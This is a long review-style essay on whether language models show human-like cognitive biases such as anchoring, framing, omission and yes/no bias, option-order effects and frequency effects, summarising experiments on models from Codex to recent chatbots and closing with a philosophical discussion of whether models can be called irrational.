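Jones and Steinhardt based their tests of Codex on this idea. They used the useless line that Codex copied to imitate a framing effect, and the half-correct solution to imitate anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number or idea they have just encountered. CodeGen, Salesforce's code-writing model, made the same mistakes. It wrote the useless line in 70.7% of its programs when the line was in the prompt, and almost never otherwise.

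Another of Jones and Steinhardt's experiments drew on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Programmers add up squares more often than they square a sum, so Codex might write the familiar program when asked for the unfamiliar one. Across 12 pairs of operations, its accuracy was 50% in the familiar order and 17% in the other. Where reversing the order led to errors, 75% of the programs solved the familiar problem instead.

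People also sometimes answer an easier question than the one they were asked. To look for a similar error in Codex, Jones and Steinhardt asked it to write simple functions with misleading names, such as one called "product_plus_2" that should add its inputs. Accuracy on 90 such prompts fell from 100% to below 5%, and between 52% and 80% of the programs did what the name suggested.

This kind of error could destroy someone's work. When Jones and Steinhardt asked for code to delete only the files that used *every* software package on a list, Codex wrote correct code for 90% of prompts with one or two packages. With three or more, its code would have deleted the wrong files on at least 80% of prompts, often because it checked for any of the packages instead of all of them.

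The evidence from GPT-3, an early general-purpose model, is weaker. Jones and Steinhardt gave it 14 estimation questions from a 1995 study of people, each with an anchor 20% or 50% above or below the true answer. Their percentages imply that, of 56 answers, 20 moved towards the anchor, 6 moved away, 7 stayed the same and 23 were gibberish. GPT-3's answers thus tended to move towards the anchor, as people's do, but some of this movement may have been sensible because the prompt presented each anchor as a fact. For example, a model that first guessed that the Mississippi was 800 miles long should raise its estimate when told that the river is more than 1,000 miles long.

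GPT-3 also reproduced a well-known framing effect. People tend to prefer saving 200 of 600 lives for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but their preference reverses when the same options are described in terms of deaths. GPT-3 likewise chose the gamble far more often when the wording was about people not being saved. But when Jones and Steinhardt raised the gamble's chance of success, GPT-3 chose it under both wordings.

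Binz and Schulz (2023) tested GPT-3 with methods from experimental psychology in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, and later researchers cite their study as early evidence of human-like biases. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 showed several human effects, including priming (the influence of an earlier stimulus on a later response), but not anchoring. Whether GPT-3 showed anchoring seems to have depended on how the experimenters asked.

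### An anchoring question from prompt to score

In Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiment on anchoring, people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who had first been asked whether the figure was above or below 10%, and 45% among those first asked about 65%. Psychologists measure the effect with an anchoring index:

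anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index here is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did.

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) measured this bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They used 62 questions from an online prediction game, which were also put to people in an earlier study, and ran each version of each question 30 times.

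In one question, the model must predict the price of a Tesla share at 1 p.m. the following Tuesday. The prompt gives the price at the same time the week before, $334.34. A second version adds that day's lowest price, $326.00, and a third instead adds the highest, $343.55. GPT-4 gave the same answer in all 30 runs of the version with no anchor. Its average guess was $4.20 higher with the high anchor than with the low one. The anchors were $17.55 apart, so the index, calculated with averages instead of medians, is 4.20/17.55, or 0.24.

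Another question asks for Sunday's temperature in Ottawa, given that last Sunday's was 68°F. The anchors are forecasts by other players, 60°F from Tom and 76°F from Sally. GPT-4's average answers were 12.69 degrees apart, which gives an index of 0.79.

The Ottawa result is weaker evidence of irrationality than the Tesla result, although its anchoring effect appears much larger. Tom may know something about the weather. Someone who gave his forecast the same weight as last week's temperature would answer 64°F, or 72°F if the forecast came from Sally, which gives an anchoring index of 0.5. The Tesla anchors contain little that helps predict next week's price, so an effect there is harder to justify.

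Lou and Sun report an average index of 0.45 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 for people. Their results for individual questions imply that GPT-4's index averaged nearly 0.9 on the 12 questions with players' forecasts, but only about 0.25 on the 42 with factual anchors like Tesla's. The overall figure therefore combines a large, possibly reasonable effect of the forecasts with a small, probably unreasonable effect of the factual anchors.

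The direction of the effect was consistent. Across those 54 questions and three models, the answers moved against the anchors in only 11 of 162 comparisons, nine of them from GPT-3.5, the weakest model. On the other eight questions, where the basic hint was irrelevant, the answers varied too much to show a clear anchoring effect.

Lou and Sun also told GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore the players' forecasts. On one question with forecasts 8 units apart, each model's average answers still differed by exactly 8 units. Using a forecast after being told to ignore it is hard to defend as good reasoning, so this is better evidence of a real fault than the original result. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much either. Showing GPT-4 both forecasts worked better when its unanchored answer lay between them. For Ottawa, its average was then 68.5°F, almost the same as when it saw neither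 forecast.

### Tests of many biases at once

Because one prompt per bias would prove little, researchers since 2024 have built large sets of tests that repeat each bias in many settings.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. The researchers wrote a pair of templates for each bias, one with the feature that should trigger it and one without. GPT-4o then filled in each pair to fit 200 management decisions, five times per decision, making 30,000 paired tests. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and found flaws in three. They also reversed the order of the options in half the tests.

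In one anchoring test, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must choose what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service on social media, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. One version contains only this choice, while the other begins with a question about whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

Malberg and colleagues score each pair of answers from −1 to 1. They measure how far each answer lies from a reference value, subtract the second distance from the first, and divide by the larger distance. If the reference is the anchor, a model that moves from 30% to 60% goes from 57 points away to 27 points away, and scores

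(57 − 27) / 57 ≈ 0.53

On average, the 20 models scored 0.39 for anchoring, while a program that chose options at random scored 0.00. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest score, 0.67, and only one model, WizardLM-2 7B, scored below zero. This is good evidence that the lean is not due to chance. But the score is a poor measure of how much the answers changed, because it also depends on where they started. Under the same assumption about the reference, a model that moved from 80% to 90% would score 0.57, more than the one that moved from 30% to 60%.

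The sign of the score also matters. Averaging the sizes of the scores without their signs gives 0.54 for the random program and 0.36 for the real models. Ranking models by the size of their scores would therefore partly measure how erratic they are. Signed averages avoid this problem because random errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Most of the signed averages were positive, as the view predicts. The framing effect averaged 0.41, and the halo effect, in which one good quality makes unrelated qualities look better, averaged 0.34. But the averages for two biases were strongly negative. People tend to favour the status quo and hold on to losing investments, whereas the models tended to favour change. Learning from human text cannot by itself explain these reversals.

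In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested more models on fewer biases. With psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, then produced 25 versions of each with different names and numbers. They gave every version to 45 models at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with background information and instructions to be objective, and collected more than 2.8 million responses. The share of responses associated with a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

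Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that guessed at random between a biased and an unbiased answer would look biased half the time, so the small Qwen model's 57.3% may largely reflect guessing. Knipper and colleagues also count irrelevant answers as resistance to bias, which can make a model look less biased than it is. Malberg's paired design handles guessing better.

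Some of Knipper and colleagues' standards are also questionable. One question is whether Benjamin, who has tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, or James, who is formally dressed, is more likely to be a photographer. Google's Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin, and Knipper and colleagues count this as bias because the expected answer is that it could be either. But if photographers dress casually more often than other people do, Benjamin's clothes are evidence that should raise the probability that he is the photographer, by Bayes' rule. Knipper and colleagues also count it as bias to take 100 coins for certain over a gamble worth 150 on average, but under decision theory a person can rationally give up some expected winnings to avoid risk.

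*MindScope* (2024), another large set of tests, covers 12 models and reports that GPT-4 showed the fewest biases. However, it used GPT-4 as an evaluator, which could have favoured GPT-4's answers.

| Study | Models | Test items | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Steinhardt, anchoring test | GPT-3 | 14 questions | Size and direction of the anchor | 20 answers moved towards the anchor and 6 away |
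| Lou and Sun | 3 GPT models | 62 questions, 30 runs each | The anchor, with one prompt template | Average index of 0.45 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for people |
| Malberg and colleagues | 20 | 30,000 pairs for 30 biases | Scenario and order of options | Anchoring score of 0.39, compared with 0.00 for random choice |
| Knipper and colleagues | 45 | 27,500 prompts for 8 biases | Names, numbers and level of detail | 17.8% to 57.3% biased answers |

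The complaint about relying on one prompt applies least to the two largest studies. It applies partly to Lou and Sun's study, which used many questions but a single template. But their 30 runs per question give a better idea of chance variation than the single answer per version that Malberg and colleagues collected at temperature zero.

### Believable conclusions and double standards

Not all the evidence concerns estimates and choices. People often judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, even when they have been asked only whether the conclusion follows. For example:

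All dogs have lungs. All mammals have lungs. Therefore, all dogs are mammals.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. Replacing "mammals" with "cats" leaves the logic unchanged and makes the mistake obvious. Psychologists call this kind of influence a content effect. Another example is how people improved when Wason's cards became stamped envelopes. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that believable content helps language models with logic problems, as it helps people. Song and colleagues likewise write that models struggle more with abstract or unfamiliar topics.

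Content effects are useful to an evaluator, who can change an argument's subject while keeping its logical form fixed, because logic supplies a clear right answer. Someone judging whether dogs are mammals should use what they know about dogs, but that knowledge should not affect their judgment of whether the argument is valid. The biased answer is therefore harder to defend here than in the photographer question.

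Vitali and Banaji (2026) report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet condemned others for a kind of judgement that the models also made. People have shown a similar double standard. When told that a man and a woman have both performed surgery, people may judge the man more likely to be a doctor because they think more doctors are men. Yet people criticise the morality and intelligence of others who make this kind of judgement, and some will pay to punish them.

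An experimenter can identify a double standard without deciding whether the judgement is right, because a judgement based on group averages and a condemnation of using them can't both be correct. In people, holding both views comes close to irrationality even in Scanlon's narrow sense of a conflict with one's own judgement. In a chatbot, the two answers could have separate origins, since its developers might have trained it both to disapprove of stereotypes and to use statistics when estimating probabilities.

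Models that process images may also share people's habit of judging character from faces. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji report 13 experiments on four models, with nearly 8,000 trials in total. GPT-4o reliably judged some faces more competent or trustworthy than others, and extended these judgements to related traits. The number of experiments makes it unlikely that the result depends on a single prompt.

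### Whether similar answers come from a similar process

An anchoring index of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the anchor, or that half copied the anchor and the other half ignored it. Even identical averages therefore can't show that models and people reason in the same way.

The models' answers suggest that they often just copy the anchor. On the usual account of human anchoring, people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon. When Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3 an anchor, its revised estimate matched the anchor exactly 67% of the time. The players' forecasts were 150,000 apart on one of Lou and Sun's questions and 800,505 apart on another. The average answers from both GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed by exactly those amounts, as they would if the models had repeated the forecasts.

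A bias in a model can also have a cause with no human counterpart. People and models both tend to favour the first option in a list. Song and colleagues attribute some order effects in models to causal masking, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. They say this can make a model favour certain positions regardless of what its training text contains.

Content effects also have a simple explanation. A program trained to predict text will usually give "dogs are mammals" a higher probability than "dogs are cats". If that difference affects how the program judges arguments, it will be more likely to accept those with believable conclusions, even if it doesn't check logic the way humans do.

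The comparison between people and models would be stronger if the same changes increased or reduced the bias in both. Lou and Sun found two such matches. People and models both responded more to players' forecasts than to factual anchors, and in both, a bigger gap between anchors tended to produce a bigger gap between answers. But a careful forecaster might also respond in these ways, so the matches do not show that people and models share a fault.

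None of these studies establishes that the same process produces errors in humans and AI systems. Jones and Steinhardt's study of Codex does not depend on this, because they used human biases only to form hypotheses about where a model might fail. Those hypotheses could be correct even if Codex failed for entirely different reasons than humans do.

### Whether models only imitate people

A model might be able to answer a question correctly but still get it wrong because the prompt resembles a psychology experiment. In its training text, such questions often appear with a report of what most participants said. The model may then predict a typical participant's answer, even if it does not share the participant's bias.

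*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for six biases, including a preference for whichever answer came first and a preference for longer answers. The models compared pairs of answers to 50 questions and picked the better one. The researchers then repeated the tests, instructing the models either to answer as they believed most people would or to be aware of the bias in question.

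Overall, telling the models to answer like a typical person had little effect, while the warning made both models less biased. This fits the imitation theory, since a model that already answered like a typical person would not be expected to change when told to do so, and a warning might make it stop. But the results fit other explanations equally well. The models may not have followed the first instruction, or the warning may have made them check their answers more carefully.

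Sumita and colleagues measured the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow a majority, by telling the model that 80% of people preferred one of the answers. GPT-3.5 followed the stated majority, whichever answer it favoured, in 52% of cases. This rose to 96% when the prompt also told GPT-3.5 to answer as most people would, but the model was then following an instruction, so the rise is not evidence of greater bias.

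Imitation is a less convincing explanation when the task doesn't resemble a published experiment. Nobody had recorded how typical participants solved Jones and Steinhardt's programming problems when a useless line preceded them, so Codex had no such answers to copy. It may have been imitating unfinished code, but that is different from imitating a biased person. Malberg and colleagues' management decisions are also mostly new, although a model could recognise the design of a familiar experiment despite the new details.

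Whether a model is imitating people may not matter to someone who wants to predict its errors. A purchasing assistant that anchors on the first price it is given will overpay either way. The distinction matters more to someone trying to fix the problem, because a better prompt may be enough if the model can already produce the right answer, but otherwise it will need further training.

Wider comparisons suggest that models only partly resemble people. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews research on models' economic choices, including work by Bini and colleagues on beliefs and preferences, and places models somewhere between human biases and economic rationality. On some measures, models fall outside that range. They discount future rewards more steeply than people do and are more influenced by small changes in how a choice is presented. Macmillan-Scott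 and Musolesi, whom Lou and Sun cite, likewise found that GPT models are often biased, but not in the way people are.

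## The view that AI errors are systematic but unlike human ones

On this view, many of the mistakes that AI models make recur predictably, but people don't make them, so tests based on human psychology miss them. Suppose a model picks option C whenever it is unsure. In a test for anchoring with the options in random order, its wrong answers would match the anchor no more often than expected by chance. An evaluator might therefore conclude that the mistakes were random, even though they were systematic.

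Models could pick up such faults from their training and from the way they process text. They learn to predict the next word in billions of documents and are then adjusted to fit people's ratings of their replies, which is not how people learn to reason. A person can also look back and forth between the options in a question, whereas most language models process text in one direction. Learning from human writing may give a model some human biases, but the rest of the process could still add others.

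### Wrong answers that people seldom give

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, were among the first to state this view clearly. They gave seven models twelve problems from the psychology of reasoning, including Wason's selection task and the Linda problem, and asked each question ten times. They recorded whether each final answer was correct and whether the response resembled a human one. A wrong answer counted as human-like only if it showed a bias that psychologists had studied in people.

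| Model | Right, sound reasoning | Right, faulty reasoning | Wrong, human-like | Wrong in other ways | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
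| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

Each row covers 120 answers, so the percentages work out to 419 wrong answers, of which 80 (19%) were human-like. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like mistakes, but it still made twice as many mistakes of other kinds.

It is hard to imagine a person making some of the other mistakes. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to the third. Switching wins two times in three. The smallest Llama 2 model wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, then concluded that switching made no difference. Contradictions like this are a difficulty for Stich's account of belief, which depends on how much the believer resembles us.

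Bard, an early Google chatbot, made a different kind of mistake on a version of Wason's task with letters and stamps. It first named only one letter to turn over, then correctly identified two in its explanation, but repeated its first answer at the end. It may have repeated the mistake because a model that writes one token at a time can't go back and change its opening. Of Bard's 49 wrong answers, 16 came with correct reasoning.

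Three of the twelve problems were versions that people find easier, with more context or explanation. The models generally improved on only one, a problem about AIDS testing, and the Llama models did not improve on that one either. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models did better on the classic versions because those versions were in the training data.

These results are better evidence that the errors are unlike human ones than that they are systematic. "Wrong in other ways" is a leftover category that mixes bad arithmetic, false statements and illogical arguments, and twelve problems are too few to show what patterns it contains. The models are also several generations old. Still, an evaluator who counted only the human-like mistakes in this study would have missed four fifths of the errors.

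### Whether inconsistency is a systematic failure

The same model often answered the same problem correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this an additional layer of irrationality and a clear difference from people. Their comparison is incomplete because a person remembers the first attempt, and the study can't show how consistent people would be if they forgot it.

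A model's inconsistency can be systematic even if each error comes from chance. If a model fails a problem in four runs out of ten, nobody can predict which four, so each failure is isolated. But anyone who has seen the ten runs can predict that the model will keep giving incompatible answers to that problem, some of which must be wrong. Because the inconsistency recurs predictably under ordinary conditions, it is a routine failure.

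Drawing answers at random can also break the rule in decision theory of choosing the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a model has good grounds for thinking that one answer is 70% likely to be right and another 30%. If it always gives the more likely answer, it will be right 70% of the time. If it draws its answer at random with those probabilities, it will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

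Inconsistency can vary by model and by question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests to each of two models about whether to pull a lever in the trolley problem, which sacrifices one person to save several. GPT-4o advised pulling it 41.5% of the time and not pulling it 30.7% of the time, and avoided a clear answer in most of the remaining runs. o1-mini advised pulling it 99.2% of the time. When the only way to save the group was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never advised it and said "no" in 89% of runs. o1-mini was less consistent on this question, answering "yes" in 40.1% of runs and "no" in 19.4%, and refusing in many others.

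Giving different advice on the same dilemma is less clearly a fault than giving different answers to the same probability problem, because a reasonable adviser might think either choice permissible. Taking the most common of several answers removes much of the inconsistency between runs, but it doesn't help when a model's answers depend on how the question is phrased.

### Advice that flips with the question

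Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared advice on moral dilemmas from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with the responses of a representative sample of 285 Americans. They then repeated and extended the comparison with two further groups of nearly 500 people each. The models exaggerated a human bias that psychologists call omission bias, preferring inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

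Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models leaned towards "no", while people did not. In their preprint, GPT-4o was the exception. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that both leanings also appeared in everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, such as whether to help a roommate.

A model's lean towards "no" can reverse its advice when a question is reworded. Suppose a nurse discovers that her hospital is hiding an unsafe practice. One user asks a model, "Should she report it?" and another asks, "Should she keep quiet about it?" If the model answers "no" both times, it has advised the first user that the nurse should keep quiet and the second that she should report the hospital.

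Suppose it says "yes" to the first question in 10% of runs and to the second in 20%, so it supports reporting 10% of the time under the first wording and 80% under the second. Its average support is 45%, which is nearly neutral, but a tester who asked only the first question would think it firmly opposed to whistleblowing. Like the consistency checks on forecasts, this test doesn't require an agreed right answer.

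The evidence for omission bias is less consistent. o1-mini almost always favoured action in the trolley problem, and the models that Malberg and colleagues tested on management decisions tended to favour change. The preference for inaction may therefore depend on the model and the kind of decision. It is also harder to call an error, since causing harm is worse than allowing it under some moral theories.

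People tend to agree with survey questions regardless of their content. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for this tendency in models and found that they leaned towards "no" instead, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

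### What the word "no" is doing

A model's answer to a yes/no question may be biased toward the word "no", toward whichever option comes last, or toward rejecting a proposal. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested for these biases separately in ten recent models, some at several levels of reasoning, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million requests. Its basic pair of questions differed in a single word, "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE", and the study also varied whether the instruction ended "yes or no" or "no or yes".

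With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's support for a course of action was on average 91 percentage points lower when "yes" meant supporting it than when "no" did. Huang attributes 70 of those points to a bias toward the word "no" and 21 to a bias toward the option listed last. If "no" were listed first, the two biases would oppose each other and the gap would be about 49 points. Extended reasoning reduced the original gap by 70 points.

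Huang's results count against explaining these answers as honest neutrality, where someone who neither approves nor opposes says "no" to both questions. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no bias toward the word "no". The bias also shrank sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no".

A model can pass this test and still have a related fault. For GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning, swapping "approve" and "oppose" made little difference. But when Huang used letters for the answers and balanced their meanings and order, Luna had a preference of 0.42, out of a maximum of 1, for the affirmative answer to either question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb, the preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Luna's preference may therefore be specific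 to one way of wording the question.

Huang also describes how much the wording should matter on close and easy questions. If θ is the model's underlying opinion of a course of action, from −1 to 1, the probability that it supports that course is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here m is the effect of the question's wording, which changes sign when the question is reversed, and s measures how gradually the model moves from "no" to "yes" as its opinion, θ, changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), reversing the question changes its support from 73% to 27%. If it strongly favours the course of action (θ = 0.8), its support falls only from 99% to 95%. A test made up of questions on which the model has a strong opinion would therefore barely detect the effect of wording, even though m is the same.

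The most useful evidence that the errors are patterned comes from a part of Huang's study without yes/no answers. The models rated how acceptable or right each course of action was under 24 forms of question, which varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The total variation between forms was modest, and much smaller than the largest effects of "yes" and "no". In the median configuration, the form itself accounted for about 90% of this variation, and randomness between repeated runs accounted for the other 10%.

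### Option order

Dependence on the order of the options is partly human, since people also tend to favour the first item in a list. Models differ from people in what triggers it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested it by making A the correct answer to every MMLU question, then B, then C, then D. If order didn't matter, accuracy would be the same each time. These are some of the gaps they found between the best and worst positions, in percentage points:

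| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step | Japanese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The smaller non-English tests used 1,425 questions, so gaps of two or three points in them could be mostly noise, but GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese is too large for that. A person fluent in both languages has no obvious reason to be affected by option order in Chinese but hardly at all in English.

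Worked examples in the prompt can make the problem worse. Adding five increased the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven mix of answer letters in the examples may be partly responsible. A student who saw five solved problems would be unlikely to use their answer letters to predict the sixth.

One-way processing offers a partial explanation, because a model processes option A before it reads option D. If it then writes out its reasoning, it can compare the options again after reading them all. Answering step by step narrowed the gap in English for six of the eight models tested, but the gap stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and widened for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less sensitive to position when Li and colleagues turned on its longer reasoning mode.

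A similar effect occurs when a model has to find an answer in a set of documents. Li and colleagues varied the position of the relevant document among 20 and found that most models did best when it came near the beginning or end. For GPT-5.2, the gap was under three points in all four languages tested.

These gaps probably understate how often order changes an answer. As *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) explains, a model can be sensitive to order without favouring any position overall. A new order can make some answers wrong and others right, and these changes can offset each other, just as with changes of wording. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, therefore tests every possible order for each question, 24 when there are four options. The title refers to the same difficulty as Huang's formula, which is that when a model knows nearly all the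 answers, few of its choices are close enough for position to influence.

### Answers that are common in the training text

A model trained to predict text may also do better when the right answer is a common string of words than when it is a rare one. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that this should hold even for tasks in which a fixed procedure determines the answer, regardless of how common that answer is.

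In a code that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, "dbu" decodes to "cat" and "dbv" decodes to "cau". The procedure is equally simple for both, but a model might write "cat" in both cases because "cau" is so rare.

The mistake can come from a rule that usually works. Suppose the model assumes a 1% chance that the last letter of "dbv" should have been "u", and suppose "cat" is 10,000 times as common as "cau". Multiplying the relative frequency by the odds of a misprint gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of "cat" (10,000 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 101). This reasoning would work for a smudged note, but it fails for a code that the user has typed correctly, just as the toad's rule about small moving things fails for metal pellets.

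Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, likewise say that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training text. Token bias, a dependence on familiar names and surface wording, is closely related to this effect.

Song and colleagues describe a wider difficulty models have in setting aside learned patterns when the context changes, which some researchers attribute to training on next-word prediction. Earlier information also interferes with models much more than with people. Someone who reads three successive updates to a patient's dose can usually recall the latest, but a model may return one of the earlier figures.

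Frequency effects need careful controls because rare answers often belong to hard questions. The code avoids this problem because every three-letter string takes the same three steps to decode. A person skimming could make the same mistake, so the mistake alone doesn't show that the error is peculiar to machines. The evidence would be stronger if a model kept making it when told to decode each letter exactly.

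### Whether these are faults of reasoning

The main objection to this view is that it treats defects of an interface or of training as defects of reasoning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about those judgements do not stand. If the objection is right, such a test shows how a model handles labels but shows little about how it reasons about right and wrong.

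Huang's study is the best evidence for the objection. When models could state their decisions in their own words, they committed to one course in 97.5% of responses. Two other models, used as judges, agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both classified. In the median configuration, those decisions correlated at 0.87 with the model's ratings of the same dilemmas. The models evidently had fairly stable judgements that a single yes/no question could misrepresent.

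Cheung and colleagues' last experiment supports the objection's point about training. According to Dolan, they compared a version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text with one that Meta had trained further as a chatbot. The chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, but the original did not, and neither did a third version trained on data from psychology experiments. This also counts against the idea that models simply absorb these biases from human writing.

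The reply is that Stich's question concerns the pattern of errors, whatever its origin. People's habits of inference come from evolution, upbringing and schooling, and a doctor who ignores base rates because of poor teaching still ignores them. Psychologists also count human framing effects as departures from rational choice, even though they depend on the question's wording. By that standard, a model that predictably gives opposite advice on the same facts also departs from rational choice.

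This reply works well against the appeal to training, because every reasoner's habits have some cause. It works less well when the cause lies outside the model. If software draws answers at random and a user can stop the resulting inconsistency by changing a setting, the fault belongs to the whole system the user is dealing with, and another system could use the same model without that fault.

The effects of "yes" and "no" lie between these cases. An automated filter that uses only a one-word verdict will make predictable mistakes, even if the model would have answered correctly in a paragraph. But if the model's answers are stable in free text and unstable only in yes/no form, its errors may be performance errors even though they are systematic, like those of a speaker who knows the grammar but keeps stumbling over the same sentence.

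## The view that AI systems cannot properly be called irrational

A speaker who stumbles over a sentence has broken rules that she knows. Saying the same of a language model assumes that it is the kind of thing that can follow or break rules of reasoning. A toaster that burns the bread every morning fails in a recurring and predictable way, but nobody would call it irrational, because it cannot follow or break such rules.

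*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of failing to be rational. A thing is *irrational* if norms of rationality apply to it and it breaks them, and *arational* if, like a toaster, it isn't subject to those norms. Some philosophers think language models are arational because they have no beliefs. A separate objection, which Gigerenzer and others first raised about people, is that logic and probability theory are the wrong standard for judging a reasoner.

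### Whether language models have beliefs

The argument from belief is short:

1. Norms of rationality apply only to things that have beliefs or similar states.
2. Language models have no such states.
3. So norms of rationality do not apply to language models.

The first premise is hard to dispute if being rational means having beliefs that fit together and respond to evidence. People sometimes call a machine rational just because it does what it should, but in that sense "irrational" means only that the machine works badly.

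The second premise has several defences. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a chatbot that prints "95%" has not made any claim, reasonable or unreasonable. By contrast, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) finds quite strong evidence that models represent the world.

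Hofweber and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that models represent the world, but they argue that a representation is a belief only if being false makes it defective. A man who falsely believes that he is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, which he would not have made by merely imagining it. A model trained only to predict text has no states that are defective when false. If most of its training text says that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, an internal state that leads the model to predict this claim works as it should, even though the claim is false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models are generally arational.

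Chatbots are different because developers train them further on people's ratings, and raters can reward true answers. The model then has its internal states partly because they help it produce true statements, and Hofweber and colleagues think this can make those states beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text chosen for its accuracy might have the same effect. The second premise could therefore be true of a basic text predictor and false of the chatbot built from it.

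One difficulty is that raters reward what they *think* is true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, so a rater who neglects base rates would reward the answer "95%". Training on problems with checkable answers avoids this in mathematics and programming, but not in most other subjects.

Another difficulty is that the account depends on the developers' purposes. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish text that someone selected for being true from text that merely happens to be true. Suppose two developers train identical models on identical text, one choosing it for its accuracy and the other for its low price. On this account, only the first model would have beliefs, even though no test of the models' answers could distinguish them.

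### Coherence in a model trained on contradictory text

If a chatbot does have beliefs, they should be coherent. It should not believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, and its degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. To measure a degree of belief, or *credence*, Hofweber and colleagues look at the probabilities the model gives to possible replies when someone asks whether a claim is true:

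credence = probability of assenting / (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.45 to "yes" and similar replies, 0.30 to "no" and similar replies, and 0.25 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence in the claim is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. If its credence in the opposite claim is also 0.60, the two add up to 1.20 instead of 1.

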